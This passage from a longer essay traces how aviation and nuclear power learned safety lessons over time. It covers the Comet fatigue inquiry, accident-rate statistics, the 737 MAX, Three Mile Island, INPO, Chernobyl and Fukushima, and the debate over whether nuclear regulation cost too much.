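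BOAC stopped its Comet services at once. A committee from the airline, the manufacturer and the Air Registration Board listed possible causes, including fire, control failure and fatigue in the wings. The committee thought fire was the most likely cause and ordered many modifications. The Registration Board's chairman wrote that these would "cover every possibility that imagination has suggested". A separate advisory body, the Air Safety Board, told the minister that nobody had found the cause but recommended resuming normal service. Flights resumed on 23 March. Sixteen days later a third Comet, Yoke Yoke, broke up near Naples, killing 21 people, and the minister withdrew the Comet's certificate.

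None of the modifications strengthened the cabin. Salvage crews had recovered only part of the Elba wreckage when flights resumed, and investigators did not receive the front of the cabin until a week after the Naples crash.

The government gave the problem to the Royal Aircraft Establishment, its research centre at Farnborough. On 18 April the director, Arnold Hall, decided to test a complete cabin. A rupture in a cabin filled with compressed air would have released as much energy as a 500-pound bomb and destroyed the evidence, so the engineers used water, as boiler inspectors did. They enclosed the fuselage of a Comet called Yoke Uncle in a tank, with its wings sticking out of the sides, and repeatedly raised and lowered the cabin pressure while jacks flexed the wings. Time's *The Fate of Yoke Peter* reports that this reproduced the strain of a three-hour flight in five minutes.

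Yoke Uncle had already made 1,230 pressurised flights. After 1,830 more simulated flights in the tank, its cabin split from the corner of a window. Each simulated flight took five minutes, so the engineers had reproduced about 5,500 hours of flying in the equivalent of six days of continuous pumping.

The wreckage supported the same explanation. The wings had scratches and paint from the cabin on them, in a pattern that could have formed only if the wings were still whole when the cabin burst. An Italian fishing boat then recovered a piece of the cabin roof with signs of fatigue at a bolt hole near the corner of a window that covered a radio aerial. The court concluded that fatigue had destroyed Yoke Peter. Too little of Yoke Yoke survived for a firm finding, but fatigue would also explain its loss. The Air Registration Board's chief technical officer was not entirely convinced, because two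 failures at around 1,000 flights seemed improbable if a typical cabin lasted 3,000, but he could not suggest another cause.

### Why the earlier tests had misled

In the summer of 1953, before the Elba crash, de Havilland had pressurized a front section of the cabin to working pressure about 16,000 times. Including earlier tests, the section went through about 18,000 cycles before it cracked at a window corner. The company expected an aircraft to make about 10,000 flights in its working life, so the margin looked ample.

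| Cabin | Loaded beforehand to twice working pressure? | Pressure cycles at failure |
|---|---|---|
| De Havilland's test section | Yes | About 18,000 |
| Yoke Uncle, in the tank | No | 3,060 |
| Yoke Peter, near Elba | No | 1,290 |
| Yoke Yoke, near Naples | No | 900 |

The main reason for the difference was probably the strength test. De Havilland had calculated a stress of 28,000 psi near the window corners, but this was an average over two or three inches of metal. At the edge, Farnborough's measurements implied about 43,000 psi. Doubling the cabin pressure should have raised this to 86,000 psi, well above the alloy's breaking strength of about 65,000 psi.

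The test section survived because the alloy stretches before it breaks. In de Havilland's strength test, small areas at the window corners stretched permanently, while the skin around them stayed elastic. When the pressure came off, the surrounding skin contracted and squeezed the stretched areas. At working pressure these areas then carried much less stress than the same points on a new aircraft, so they took longer to crack. The strength test had therefore made the section more resistant to fatigue than the Comets that carried passengers.

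De Havilland's chief structural engineer told the court that he had known overloading might lengthen the section's life, but had thought the margin was large enough to cover it. The court accepted this as reasonable given what engineers then knew. It called the overloading at least a partial explanation and found other weaknesses in the test. A stiff bulkhead near the windows had altered the stresses around them. The company had also tested only one specimen, although the fatigue lives of apparently identical structures could differ by a factor of nine or more. But one-ninth of 18,000 flights is still 2,000, so ordinary variation alone would not account for the two losses.

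In 1956 British regulators began to require fatigue tests on a complete cabin not already used for strength tests, according to the US Federal Aviation Administration's *De Havilland DH-106 Comet 1*. A redesigned Comet returned to service in 1958, but by then Boeing and other manufacturers were introducing their own jets, designed so that if one part cracked, others could carry its load.

The FAA groups the Calcutta crash with the other two, though it acknowledges that the official cause has always been the storm. It also regards the Comet losses as precursors of later fatigue accidents. In 1988 an Aloha Airlines Boeing 737 lost much of its cabin roof after nearly 90,000 flights. By then the industry had understood fatigue for more than thirty years, but airlines still had to find the cracks in ageing aircraft.

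### From accidents to ordinary flights

The Comets carried no flight recorders, so investigators had to reconstruct the final seconds from scratches and paint on the wreckage. David Warren, an Australian scientist who had worked on the Comet problem, proposed in 1954 that aircraft should carry a crash-resistant recorder for cockpit sounds and instrument readings. American regulators required simple data recorders on high-flying airliners from 1958 and added voice recorders in the 1960s. The early data recorders scratched a few measurements, such as speed, height and heading, onto metal foil. Modern recorders store dozens or hundreds and often let investigators establish what happened within days.

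An investigator also needs to be free to blame the regulator. The 1926 Act made the Department of Commerce responsible for both navigation aids and accident investigation. When an airliner crashed in Missouri in 1935, killing Senator Bronson Cutting, the department blamed the airline, while a Senate committee blamed the department's own navigation services. Congress created an independent Air Safety Board in 1938 but abolished it two years later. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) opened in 1967 inside the Department of Transportation and became fully independent in 1975, giving American aviation a lasting independent investigator almost half a century after its first safety law.

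International rules state that the purpose of an investigation is to prevent accidents rather than to assign blame or liability. American law also bars lawyers from using NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. These protections make it easier for companies and crews to be candid, although police and courts can still conduct their own inquiries. The Comet inquiry took place before investigation was separated from blame, and its report had a chapter on responsibility. Lawyers represented each party. De Havilland nevertheless cooperated fully, repaired the test cabin after its first failure and helped build the tank.

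The NTSB can only recommend changes, but the FAA can order them by issuing an airworthiness directive, which requires every operator of an aircraft type to inspect or alter it by a deadline. A single finding can therefore lead to changes across a whole fleet, and regulators in other countries usually follow. Nineteenth-century boiler inspectors had no comparable way to correct every boiler with the same defect.

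This system still depended on crashes to reveal hazards. In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Washington and hit a mountain in Virginia, killing 92 people. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had misread the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning had not reached TWA.

The Aviation Safety Reporting System opened in 1976 to share such warnings. Pilots, air traffic controllers and others send accounts of near misses and mistakes to NASA, which has no power to punish them and removes their names before releasing the information. If a pilot breaks a rule by accident and reports it promptly, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents. Proposals for AI incident reporting often cite the system as a model. Its main limitation is that reports are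 voluntary, so many reports about one airport may mean either that the airport is dangerous or that its pilots report problems more diligently.

Data from ordinary flights can fill this gap. European airlines had studied such data for decades, and the FAA began a demonstration programme with American airlines in 1995. Computers search every flight's recordings for events such as an overly fast approach or an overly steep descent. Because the airline knows how many flights it made, it can calculate how often these events occur and see whether new training reduces the rate. Airlines usually agree with pilots' unions not to use the recordings for discipline. In the late 1990s, regulators and companies formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team to choose safety measures jointly. Boeing's *Statistical Summary of Commercial Jet Airplane Accidents* (2026) notes that the team uses accident categories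 to check whether its measures are working, the last step in the learning cycle.

### How far the risk fell

Boeing's yearly chart shows more than 35 fatal accidents per million departures in 1959, its first year, and fewer than five in 1969. Few jets were flying in 1959, so a handful of accidents could produce a very high rate, but the fall over the decade is too large to dismiss as chance.

Estimates of deaths per passenger cover a longer period. MIT News' *Study* reports estimates by Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of the risk that a person boarding a commercial flight will die on that journey, whether in an accident or a deliberate attack.

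| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Improvement on previous period |
|---|---|---|
| 1968–77 | 1 in 350,000 | |
| 1978–87 | 1 in 750,000 | 2.1 times |
| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 times |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 times |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 times |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 times |

The risk fell 39-fold in about half a century. Barnett credits new technology, such as collision-avoidance systems, along with training and the work of the FAA and NTSB, but the study measured the trend, not its causes. The timing of the fall is only limited evidence of what caused it. Protected reporting began in 1976, so it cannot explain the steep fall of the 1960s, and the risk did not obviously fall faster in the decades just after 1976. The risk fell fastest in 2008–17, after it had become common for airlines to analyse ordinary flights, but newer aircraft were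 replacing older ones at the same time.

The risk also differed greatly between countries. Barnett and Reig Torra divided countries into three groups by safety record. In the two safer groups, the risk in 2018–22 was about 1 in 80 million. Passengers in the remaining countries faced 36.5 times the risk of those in the safest group, or about 1 in 2.2 million. That was still slightly worse than the world average for 1998–2007, although most of the relevant lessons were public.

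Counts for a single year depend heavily on definitions. The airlines' trade body, IATA (2026), recorded 51 accidents in 2025, eight of them fatal, in 38.7 million flights. Boeing and Airbus' *A Statistical Analysis of Commercial Aviation Accidents* give smaller totals:

| 2025 | IATA | Boeing | Airbus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft covered | Jets and turboprops from 5,700 kg | Larger jets, except Soviet, Russian and Chinese types | Most jets with over 40 seats |
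| Flights | 38.7 million | 33.1 million | 35.2 million |
| Accidents | 51 | 36 | 6 aircraft lost |
| Fatal accidents | 8 | 3 | 3 |
| Fatal accidents per million flights | 0.21 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

Four of IATA's eight fatal accidents involved turboprops, which Boeing and Airbus leave out of their counts. The two manufacturers also exclude the crash of Air India flight 171 until investigators classify its cause. That crash killed 241 of the 394 people who died on board aircraft in IATA's count. Neither approach is wrong, but comparing one organization's figure for one year with a different organization's figure for the next could suggest a large change in safety when none had occurred.

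By every count, fatal accidents are now so rare that little can be learned from a single year's figures. IATA's five-year averages show one fatal accident for every 3.5 million flights in 2012–16 and one for every 5.6 million in 2021–25. The number of accidents has fallen as well as the rate. Boeing reports about half as many fatal accidents in 2016–25 as in the previous ten years, although departures rose by 22%. On steamboats and American roads, by contrast, growing traffic offset much of the improvement in the rate.

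### What new aircraft inherit

Airbus sorts jets into four generations by their cockpit technology. The final column below gives the latest ten-year average that Airbus plots for each.

| Generation | First service | Main change | Fatal accidents per million flights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1952 | Early autopilots, dials and gauges | 2.45 |
| 2 | 1964 | Better autopilots and automatic throttles | 1.11 |
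| 3 | 1980 | Electronic displays and navigation, terrain warnings | 0.14 |
| 4 | 1988 | Computers that keep the aircraft within safe limits | 0.04 |

Designers appear to have applied lessons from earlier aircraft by targeting the types of accident that had killed the most people. Crashes in which a crew flew a working aircraft into the ground were 87% less frequent in the third generation than in the second. Accidents caused by loss of control in flight fell by 91% between the third generation and the fourth. These figures exaggerate the contribution of design, because newer aircraft also benefited from better training, airports and air traffic control. Airbus also has a commercial interest in the comparison, since its aircraft made 79% of fourth-generation flights in 2025.

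The curves cannot show whether a new generation is dangerous at first, because Airbus starts each curve in the generation's tenth year of service and the first point combines a decade of experience. The Airbus A320 was the first fourth-generation type, and three crashed within four years of its introduction, at Habsheim in 1988, Bangalore in 1990 and near Strasbourg in 1992. New automation had removed some errors, but it made another possible at Strasbourg, where the crew probably intended to set a descent angle of 3.3 degrees but selected a descent of 3,300 feet per minute. The same cockpit control set both values, and Airbus later changed the display to make them easier to tell apart.

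Airlines have flown the Boeing 737 in four main versions, so its lifetime record helps to separate the effects of a new design from those of experience accumulated across the family. These figures cover accidents that killed people and destroyed the aircraft.

| Version | First service | Fatal losses | Per million departures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737-100 and -200 | 1968 | 51 | 0.87 |
| 737-300 to -500 | 1984 | 21 | 0.27 |
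| 737-600 to -900 | 1998 | 11 | 0.08 |
| 737 MAX | 2017 | 2 | 0.27 |

Each version of the Boeing 737 was about three times as safe as the one before it until the MAX, whose accident rate returned to that of the 1980s version. Airbus counts the MAX as a third-generation aircraft because of its cockpit technology, so the curves for each generation do not show this reversal.

### The 737 MAX

The MAX's engines were larger than those on earlier 737s and mounted further forward, which could push the nose up in some manoeuvres. Boeing added software called MCAS that moved the horizontal tail to push the nose back down. The software relied on one sensor at a time to measure the angle at which the wing met the air. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down repeatedly in normal flight. Boeing had made the system much more powerful during development but left it out of the pilots' manuals.

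In October 2018 a faulty sensor on a Lion Air 737 MAX in Indonesia triggered MCAS, software that pushed the plane's nose down. The crew switched off the electric motor that moved the tail and landed safely, but did not report the problem fully. The next day the same aircraft crashed with another crew, killing all 189 people on board. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond and allowed flights to continue while Boeing rewrote the software. In December an internal FAA analysis estimated that without a correction the fleet might suffer about 15 fatal crashes over its lifetime. An Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed in March 2019, killing 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX. It returned to American service at the end of 2020 with software that compared two sensors and could no longer push the nose down repeatedly after a single fault.

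After a Comet crashed near Elba, airlines resumed Comet flights without knowing what had gone wrong. After the Lion Air crash, investigators had the flight recorder and identified the role of MCAS within weeks, but the 737 MAX kept flying with its design unchanged. In the meantime, safety depended on pilots recognising the fault, and Boeing had underestimated how hard that would be amid several simultaneous alarms. Each decision to fly allowed a second crash, 88 days after the first for the Comet and 132 days for the MAX.

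The FAA had also delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees. The Comet inquiry had considered a similar arrangement, in which manufacturers' staff inspected aircraft under the Air Registration Board's supervision. It rejected a second set of independent inspectors because it wanted manufacturers to feel responsible for their products. Regulators have always relied partly on manufacturers' expertise, but that reliance makes it harder for them to notice when a company has misjudged its own design.

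Accident statistics alone would have been slow to reveal the 737 MAX's problem. Boeing's figures imply that the MAX had made about 7.4 million departures by the end of 2025. At the previous version's accident rate, the chance of two or more fatal losses in that many flights would be roughly one in eight. Investigators had much stronger evidence because they could see that the same fault had caused both crashes. Most other recent types have had few or no fatal losses, so the MAX does not show that every new aircraft loses the safety gains of earlier ones. Boeing's list shows no fatal losses for its 787, but only because it leaves out Air India 171.

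### Unfinished investigations

The system depends on accident investigations, but many countries still do not complete them. IATA found that only 63% of the reports on accidents from 2019 to 2023 met international obligations. Some countries never published their reports, and other reports lacked clear recommendations. The completion rate was 81% in Russia and its neighbours, 78% in North America and 19% in Africa.

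Africa also had the highest accident rate in 2025, but elsewhere accident rates did not closely match report completion rates. North Asia, which includes China, had by far the lowest accident rate although it completed only 67% of its reports. The accident rate in Russia and its neighbours was about twice the world average. Airlines can learn from investigations in other countries, so a missing report may do most of its harm outside the country that failed to publish it. IATA has set up a central collection of safety recommendations to make published ones easier to find.

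### The four dates

| | Airliners in general | Jet airliners |
|---|---|---|
| First working demonstration | 1903 | 1949 |
| First routine public use | 1919 | 1952, interrupted from 1954 to 1958 |
| First effective safety institution | 1926 | Already in place |
| Accident rate down to a tenth | No continuous series | 1970s |

The 1919 date marks the start of daily passenger flights between London and Paris. For jets, a tenth of Boeing's 1959 rate is a little over 3.5 fatal accidents per million departures. The rate had fallen almost to that level by 1969, and even first-generation jets averaged 2.45 over the ten years to about 1981. Airbus counts 1.8 million jet flights in 1965 and 8.3 million in 1975, so the improvement took tens of millions of flights.

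Jets took about 25 years to go from working demonstration to safe operation at scale, roughly half as long as the western steamboats, and they started with regulators, trained crews and accident investigators already in place. But that figure depends on the starting point. Boeing's series begins in 1959 and omits the first Comets, which had flown almost 25,000 hours when the minister withdrew their certificate. If their flights averaged just under three hours, as those of the Comet Yoke Uncle did, three losses amount to roughly 340 per million flights. Compared with that rate, jets were already about ten times safer by 1959, whereas passengers' risk of death took until about 2010 to fall tenfold from its level in Barnett and Reig Torra's first period.

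## Nuclear power: reactors that grew faster than operating experience

Enrico Fermi's team produced the first controlled nuclear chain reaction in Chicago on 2 December 1942, in a reactor that gave off about half a watt of heat. Fifteen years later, a 60-megawatt (MW) reactor at Shippingport, Pennsylvania, began supplying electricity to Pittsburgh. Its design came from work on naval reactors, and *Nuclear Reactors* (Goldberg and Rosner) counts it among the industry's early prototypes. *Innovation Pathway Study* (Gillespie, Johnson and colleagues, 2016) dates the first privately financed order for a full-scale American plant to 1963, 21 years after Fermi's experiment. Over the next twelve years, utilities ordered another 222,000 MW of capacity.

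Unlike boilers and aircraft, which spread before anyone regulated them, nuclear power had a regulator from the start. But a 1954 law required that regulator, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), both to license private reactors and to promote them. Under its two-step licensing, a utility could start building once the AEC had "reasonable assurance" that the plant would be safe, and had until fuel loading to settle the remaining questions.

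An early case showed how the two duties could conflict. In 1956 a group of utilities applied to build a fast breeder reactor, a design with little operating history, within 30 miles of Detroit. According to an official history by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which later took over the AEC's licensing work, expert advisers told the AEC they had too little information to be sure the reactor could run there without endangering the public. The AEC granted a conditional permit anyway, by three votes to one. One commissioner said that waiting for the answers "might delay a very important program". In October 1966 a loose piece of metal blocked coolant flow in the finished reactor and some of its fuel melted, but nobody was hurt.

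### Design by extrapolation

In 1963 General Electric agreed to build the 515 MW Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey for a fixed $66 million. The company expected to lose money on the contract but hoped to create a market. Its rival Westinghouse made similar offers, and utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Manufacturers argued that bigger plants would produce cheaper power, so each round of designs was larger than the last.

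| Stage | Output per reactor |
|---|---|
| Shippingport, running from 1957 | 60 MW |
| Reactors with operating experience in the late 1960s | About 200 MW or less |
| Oyster Creek, ordered 1963, running from 1969 | 515 MW |
| 28 of the reactors the AEC approved for construction in 1963–69 | 800–1,100 MW |

While Oyster Creek was still under construction, the AEC issued permits for 38 larger reactors. Gillespie and colleagues calculate that utilities had ordered 70,000 MW of nuclear capacity before the first full-scale plants of the two main types came into service. That was more than the capacity of all the reactors running in the United States ten years later. Engineers called scaling up ahead of operating experience "design by extrapolation". It had seemed to work for coal plants since the early 1950s, but by the late 1960s the largest coal units were proving unreliable.

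Reactors pose an additional problem because they can't be switched off completely. After the chain reaction stops, radioactive material in the fuel continues to give off heat, at first about 7% of what the reactor produces at full power. A plant that generates 1,000 MW of electricity produces about 3,000 MW of heat, so just after shutdown it must still remove about 200 MW. A plant that generates 200 MW of electricity must remove only about 40 MW. If cooling fails, the fuel melts. Engineers had been confident that a small reactor's containment building, the strong shell around the reactor, would hold the melted fuel. But manufacturers did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion to the reactors, and in 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a meltdown in a large plant could breach them.

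Public safety therefore depended on emergency pumps that nobody had tested at full scale. In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran trials on an electrically heated model core nine inches long, compared with 144 inches in a power reactor. About 90% of the emergency water flowed out through the simulated break without reaching the core. The model differed from a real reactor in important ways, so the result did not show that the pumps would fail, but there was little evidence that they would work. The AEC had diverted money from safety research on existing designs to the breeder programme. Between 1965 and 1970, its regulatory staff grew by about 50% and their caseload by about 600%.

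Congress split the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 and gave its licensing work to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. By then utilities had ordered almost all the reactors they would build in the twentieth century.

### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a pump failure interrupted normal cooling at Three Mile Island Unit 2, a Pennsylvania reactor that had entered commercial service three months earlier. President Jimmy Carter appointed a commission to investigate the accident, chaired by John Kemeny, a mathematician and president of Dartmouth College. Its *Report of the President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island* (1979) remains the main account.

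High pressure kept the reactor's cooling water from boiling. A tank called the pressurizer, with steam at the top and water below, controlled the pressure. When pressure rose that morning, a relief valve on the tank opened as intended but then stuck open. A light in the control room showed only that the valve had received a signal to close. The operators thought it had closed, and coolant escaped for more than two hours.

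The operators had no gauge for the water around the core and relied on the water level in the pressurizer. A high level there normally meant that the reactor had plenty of water. But with the valve open, water surged into the pressurizer while steam formed in the rest of the system, so the level rose as the reactor lost coolant. Emergency pumps had started automatically, but the operators, trained never to let the pressurizer fill completely, cut the flow from 1,000 gallons a minute to less than 100. The upper part of the core was soon out of the water, and it overheated. The Kemeny Commission found that the core would have escaped damage, even with the valve stuck open, if the operators had left the pumps alone.

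The design of the control room made the mistake easier to make. More than 100 alarms sounded in the first minutes, some important indicators were on the back of the panel, and the printer that recorded alarms fell more than an hour behind. The commission estimated that anywhere from no fuel to a few tons might have melted. Years later, camera inspections and drilling showed that about half the core had melted.

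The containment building held. The reactor's main cooling system retained about 500,000 times as much radioactive iodine as escaped. The commission cited one projection of 0.7 additional cancer deaths among the two million people within 50 miles, about 325,000 of whom would die of cancer anyway. It judged that the main health effect was severe but short-lived mental stress. It estimated the cost at $1 billion to $2 billion, or more if the owner could not repair the reactor, which never ran again.

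### The warning from Davis-Besse

Almost the same thing had happened 18 months earlier. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant whose reactor was also built by Babcock & Wilcox. The water level in the pressurizer rose, the pressure fell, and the operators cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at only 9% power and the operators stopped the leak after about 20 minutes, so there was no damage.

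At least three people understood the danger. Thirteen months before Three Mile Island, a Babcock & Wilcox engineer wrote that the same mistake at full power could uncover the core, and urged the company to send operators clear instructions. In January 1978, an NRC official pointed out that operators were likely to make such an error. An engineer at the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, analysed the misleading water level and sent the findings to the manufacturer, the NRC and the NRC's advisers. No utility received a warning from any of them.

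In this case, the learning cycle worked until the step of telling other operators, where it failed, as it had in 1974 when United's warning about the approach to Washington did not reach TWA. The commission called this a lack of "closure". People raised safety problems and sometimes studied them, but nobody made sure that the answers reached those who needed them. The commission concluded that operator error did not sufficiently explain the accident and that, given so many deficiencies, an accident of this kind was "eventually inevitable". The sociologist Charles Perrow later argued more broadly that some accidents in complex systems are unavoidable.

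Concern about large plants had also led regulators to focus on the wrong accident. Since the late 1960s they had concentrated on the sudden break of a huge pipe, which automatic equipment would have to handle within seconds. Small leaks develop slowly, and handling them depends on the operators' judgement. A 1974 study for the AEC had shown that small leaks were much more likely and could be just as damaging, but the NRC had made little systematic use of it.

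The industry's clean record had also been reassuring. American plants had accumulated more than 400 reactor-years, the total years of operation across all reactors. By the rule of three, 400 reactor-years without a serious accident exclude only rates above about one per 133 reactor-years. At that rate, the 72 reactors running in 1979 would have had a serious accident about every two years. The commission calculated from the 1974 study that an accident like Three Mile Island should have been expected by then.

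### The industry inspects itself

Nuclear companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in December 1979, less than nine months after the accident at Three Mile Island. *A Comparison of Government Regulation of Risk* (Taylor and Wolak, 2012) describes how INPO works, drawing on Joseph Rees's book *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The book's title comes from the head of Detroit Edison, who told other chief executives that each licensee was "a hostage of every other licensee", because electricity can come from other fuels and another bad accident at one plant might lead the public to demand that all of them close.

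INPO's teams, which include experienced staff from other plants, watch operators at work, examine equipment and procedures, and assess the managers. INPO also accredits training, reviews significant events, and circulates the lessons, the step that had failed after Davis-Besse. Oil & Gas Journal's *Spill panel seeks overhaul of safety culture, regulation* reports that INPO was inspecting 104 reactors every 24 months.

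INPO influences companies mainly through embarrassment. It briefs each company's chief executive in person on the results of an inspection. Once a year it gathers all the chief executives and shows them each company's name and grade, from one to five. One executive told Rees that "none of us want to be viewed as a poor performer among our peers".

Owners also face financial pressure. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957 and its later amendments, the owners of all reactors share the cost of a large accident at any one of them. Devanney, a critic of the NRC, argues that this gave owners a direct interest in each other's safety, and that a plant outside INPO would find it almost impossible to get insurance. Ellis, INPO's former chief executive, lists insurance rates among the ways of holding companies to account. Victorian boiler insurers lacked this power over owners, who could operate without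 a policy.

INPO inspections repeatedly found that managers at Philadelphia Electric's Peach Bottom plant tolerated poor standards, but letters and private meetings with the chief executive changed little. In March 1987 the NRC ordered the plant to shut down after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. INPO then assembled a panel from the industry, whose harsh criticism led the company's board to retire its top managers. Taylor and Wolak treat the case as proof of INPO's power, though the company was already under severe pressure from a regulator with legal authority.

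This system depends on secrecy. INPO at first sent its evaluations to the whole industry, and Rees noticed that inspectors softened their language because utilities feared the consequences. INPO then restricted each report to the plant's owner. Inspectors wrote more candidly, but the public could not read the reports. INPO's founders had considered a board of outsiders but decided that utilities would not accept its authority, so the companies that INPO inspects also control it.

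### Did American plants become safer?

Serious accidents are too rare to show a trend, so regulators watch milder events, such as automatic shutdowns, or scrams, in which safety equipment stops the chain reaction because something has gone wrong. The NRC gives figures for scrams and workers' radiation doses from 1985. Taylor and Wolak give capacity factors, the electricity that plants produce as a share of what they could produce at full power all year.

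| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Unplanned scrams | More than 500 in 1985 | About 50 in fiscal 2007, at 104 reactors |
| Workers' total radiation dose | 1985 level | Less than a fifth of that in 2007 |
| Average capacity factor | Under 50% in the early 1970s | Almost 91% in 2010 |

*Nuclear Plants Get High Marks* (Public Utilities Fortnightly, 1996) gives industry figures showing that unplanned automatic shutdowns fell by almost 90% between 1980 and 1995. The NRC reports that significant events, a category for the more serious failures, averaged almost zero a year for more than 25 years. Progress was not continuous. By mid-1989, six of the seven measures in the NRC's *Performance Indicators for Operating Commercial Nuclear Power Reactors* had levelled off or risen slightly.

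Research that Taylor and Wolak cite found that the risk of an unplanned outage was falling as plants gained experience before Three Mile Island, and fell faster afterward. The plants with the worst records improved most, as one would expect if INPO's pressure worked. But the NRC also tightened its rules after 1979. Later, mergers put more plants under experienced operators, and new pricing schemes rewarded owners for keeping their plants running. These changes overlapped, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused. The profit motive can also work against safety. An owner whose running costs are $15 a megawatt-hour has a strong reason to delay a shutdown when the market price reaches $3,000, as it did in Texas in 2011.

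A plant can have good indicators and a serious hidden fault. In 2002 workers at Davis-Besse, the plant where the 1977 warning began, found that leaking acid had eaten a hole through more than six inches of steel in the reactor's lid. Only a thin inner lining held back the cooling water. The damage had built up over years without triggering a shutdown, and neither the NRC nor INPO had caught it.

### Chernobyl and WANO

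Even before Three Mile Island, some safety lessons had not spread from one country to another. In 1974 a relief valve stuck open at Beznau, a Westinghouse plant in Switzerland. The crew dealt with it quickly. American rules did not require companies to report events at foreign plants.

The Soviet reactors at Chernobyl in Ukraine had two dangerous features. When their cooling water turned to steam, the chain reaction sped up, whereas in American reactors it slows down. Their control rods also had graphite sections that could briefly increase power at the bottom of the core as the rods went in. On 26 April 1986, operators running a safety test brought Unit 4 into an unstable state and then pressed the emergency shutdown button. The power surged and the reactor, which had no Western-style containment building, exploded.

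About 30 workers and firefighters died within months of the Chernobyl accident. In 2005 a group of United Nations agencies and governments estimated that up to 4,000 of the most heavily exposed people could eventually die of radiation-induced cancer, though other estimates are much higher. International investigators, relying on Soviet accounts, at first blamed mainly the operators, but in 1992 they put much more weight on the reactor's design.

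Chernobyl also had a precursor. Tests at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania in 1983 had revealed the effect of the control rods. The reactor's designers told other plants that they would restrict how far operators could withdraw the rods, but never did. Soviet engineers repeated the failure of Babcock & Wilcox and the NRC, and secrecy made it harder for outsiders to notice.

Operators from East and West founded the World Association of Nuclear Operators (WANO) in Moscow in May 1989. It copied INPO's peer inspections and exchange of event reports, and gave Western engineers access to Soviet-built plants. It lacked some of INPO's means of enforcement, because no single national regulator backed it and its members did not all belong to one insurance pool. Peer inspections were also better suited to judging how well a crew ran its plant than whether the plant was in the right place.

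### Fukushima

That weakness mattered on 11 March 2011, when a magnitude 9 earthquake struck off Japan. The reactors running at Fukushima Daiichi shut down as designed, and diesel generators took over when the earthquake cut the power supply. Less than an hour later, a tsunami about 14 metres high flooded the site, whose defences were designed for a wave of less than six metres. Most of the generators and electrical panels were in basements, which flooded. Without power for cooling, three reactors melted down over the following days.

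In 2008, engineers at TEPCO, the plant's operator, had calculated that a large offshore earthquake could send a wave of more than 15 metres onto the site. Managers asked for further study instead of building defences, and TEPCO gave its regulator the figure only four days before the disaster. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025) cites research by Juraku and Sugawara which found that Japanese nuclear governance had encouraged "strategic overlooking" of uncomfortable knowledge. Japan's nuclear regulator belonged to the ministry that promoted nuclear power, an arrangement the US Congress had abandoned in 1974.

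Japan also had warnings from abroad. In 1999 a storm flooded safety equipment at the Blayais plant in France. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the NRC told American plants to prepare to cool their reactors even if they lost much of their normal equipment. Japanese regulators learned of that order but did not require the same of their own operators. Japan's Onagawa plant was closer to the earthquake than Fukushima Daiichi and met a wave of similar height, but its builders had chosen higher ground, and its reactors shut down safely.

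Japan created a separate regulator in 2012. American plants acquired portable pumps and generators, and WANO widened its inspections to cover emergency preparation and some aspects of design. Thirty years of fewer shutdowns and better-trained crews had done little to reduce the risk from a rare flood. Plant operators can learn about frequent small errors from their own records, but evidence about the largest tsunamis comes from geology and centuries-old chronicles.

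### Did safety rules cost too much?

According to Gillespie and colleagues, American plants finished after 1975 took on average more than twice as long to build as earlier ones, and those finished after 1985 cost on average more than three times as much as their predecessors. The free-market American Institute for Economic Research (AIER, 2026) argues that "activist regulation" contributed to the delays and overruns. The libertarian Cato Institute's magazine Regulation (2025) reports that protecting against core melting and aircraft impact made the latest designs larger and more complex.

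Those rules may also have caused deaths if they kept utilities burning coal. Markandya and Wilkinson estimated in *The Lancet* in 2007 that European coal power caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, almost all from air pollution, and nuclear power less than one. A 1,000 MW reactor running 90% of the time produces about 8 terawatt-hours a year. By this estimate, replacing it with coal would cause about 200 deaths a year, though modern filters would reduce that number. Peter Lang calculated in 2017 that nuclear power could have prevented up to 9.5 million deaths worldwide if the cost and construction trends of the 1960s had continued.

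Lang's figure depends on an assumption about what would otherwise have happened. In the mid-1960s manufacturers were selling plants at a loss, so their early prices are a poor guide to what nuclear power could have cost. Gillespie and colleagues could not separate the effect of regulation from that of other causes. About half the utilities that bought reactors bought only one, so they had little chance to learn from experience. Larger reactors would have produced cheaper power if they had been as quick to build as small ones, but the extra construction time more than cancelled the saving. AIER also blames subsidies that encouraged rapid growth in plant size and many different designs.

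The decline began before Three Mile Island. Growth in electricity demand fell from 7.4% a year before the 1973 oil crisis to an average of 2.9% after 1975, and utilities cancelled all nine reactors they ordered after 1975. Vine's *Abridged History of Reactor and Fuel Cycle Technologies Development* counts about 120 cancelled orders in all. More than a year before the accident, Irvin Bupp and Jean-Claude Derian had published a book on how the "nuclear dream dissolved", according to Atomic Insights' *The History of Light Water Reactor Market Dominance*. Because demand was growing slowly, many of the cancelled reactors would not have replaced a coal plant.

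Some of the rules were probably unnecessary, but they were probably not the main reason nuclear power stopped growing. The Kemeny Commission thought they had become complex enough to harm safety, because utilities and regulators mistook compliance for safety. But safer operation brought benefits that the critics' calculations can miss. A reactor that runs at 91% of capacity instead of 50% produces 82% more electricity, and much of the additional output replaces fossil fuel. Whether to relax a rule therefore depends on what it does. Paperwork that prevents no accidents only adds cost, but a requirement that would have raised Fukushima's generators above the flood could have paid for itself many times over.

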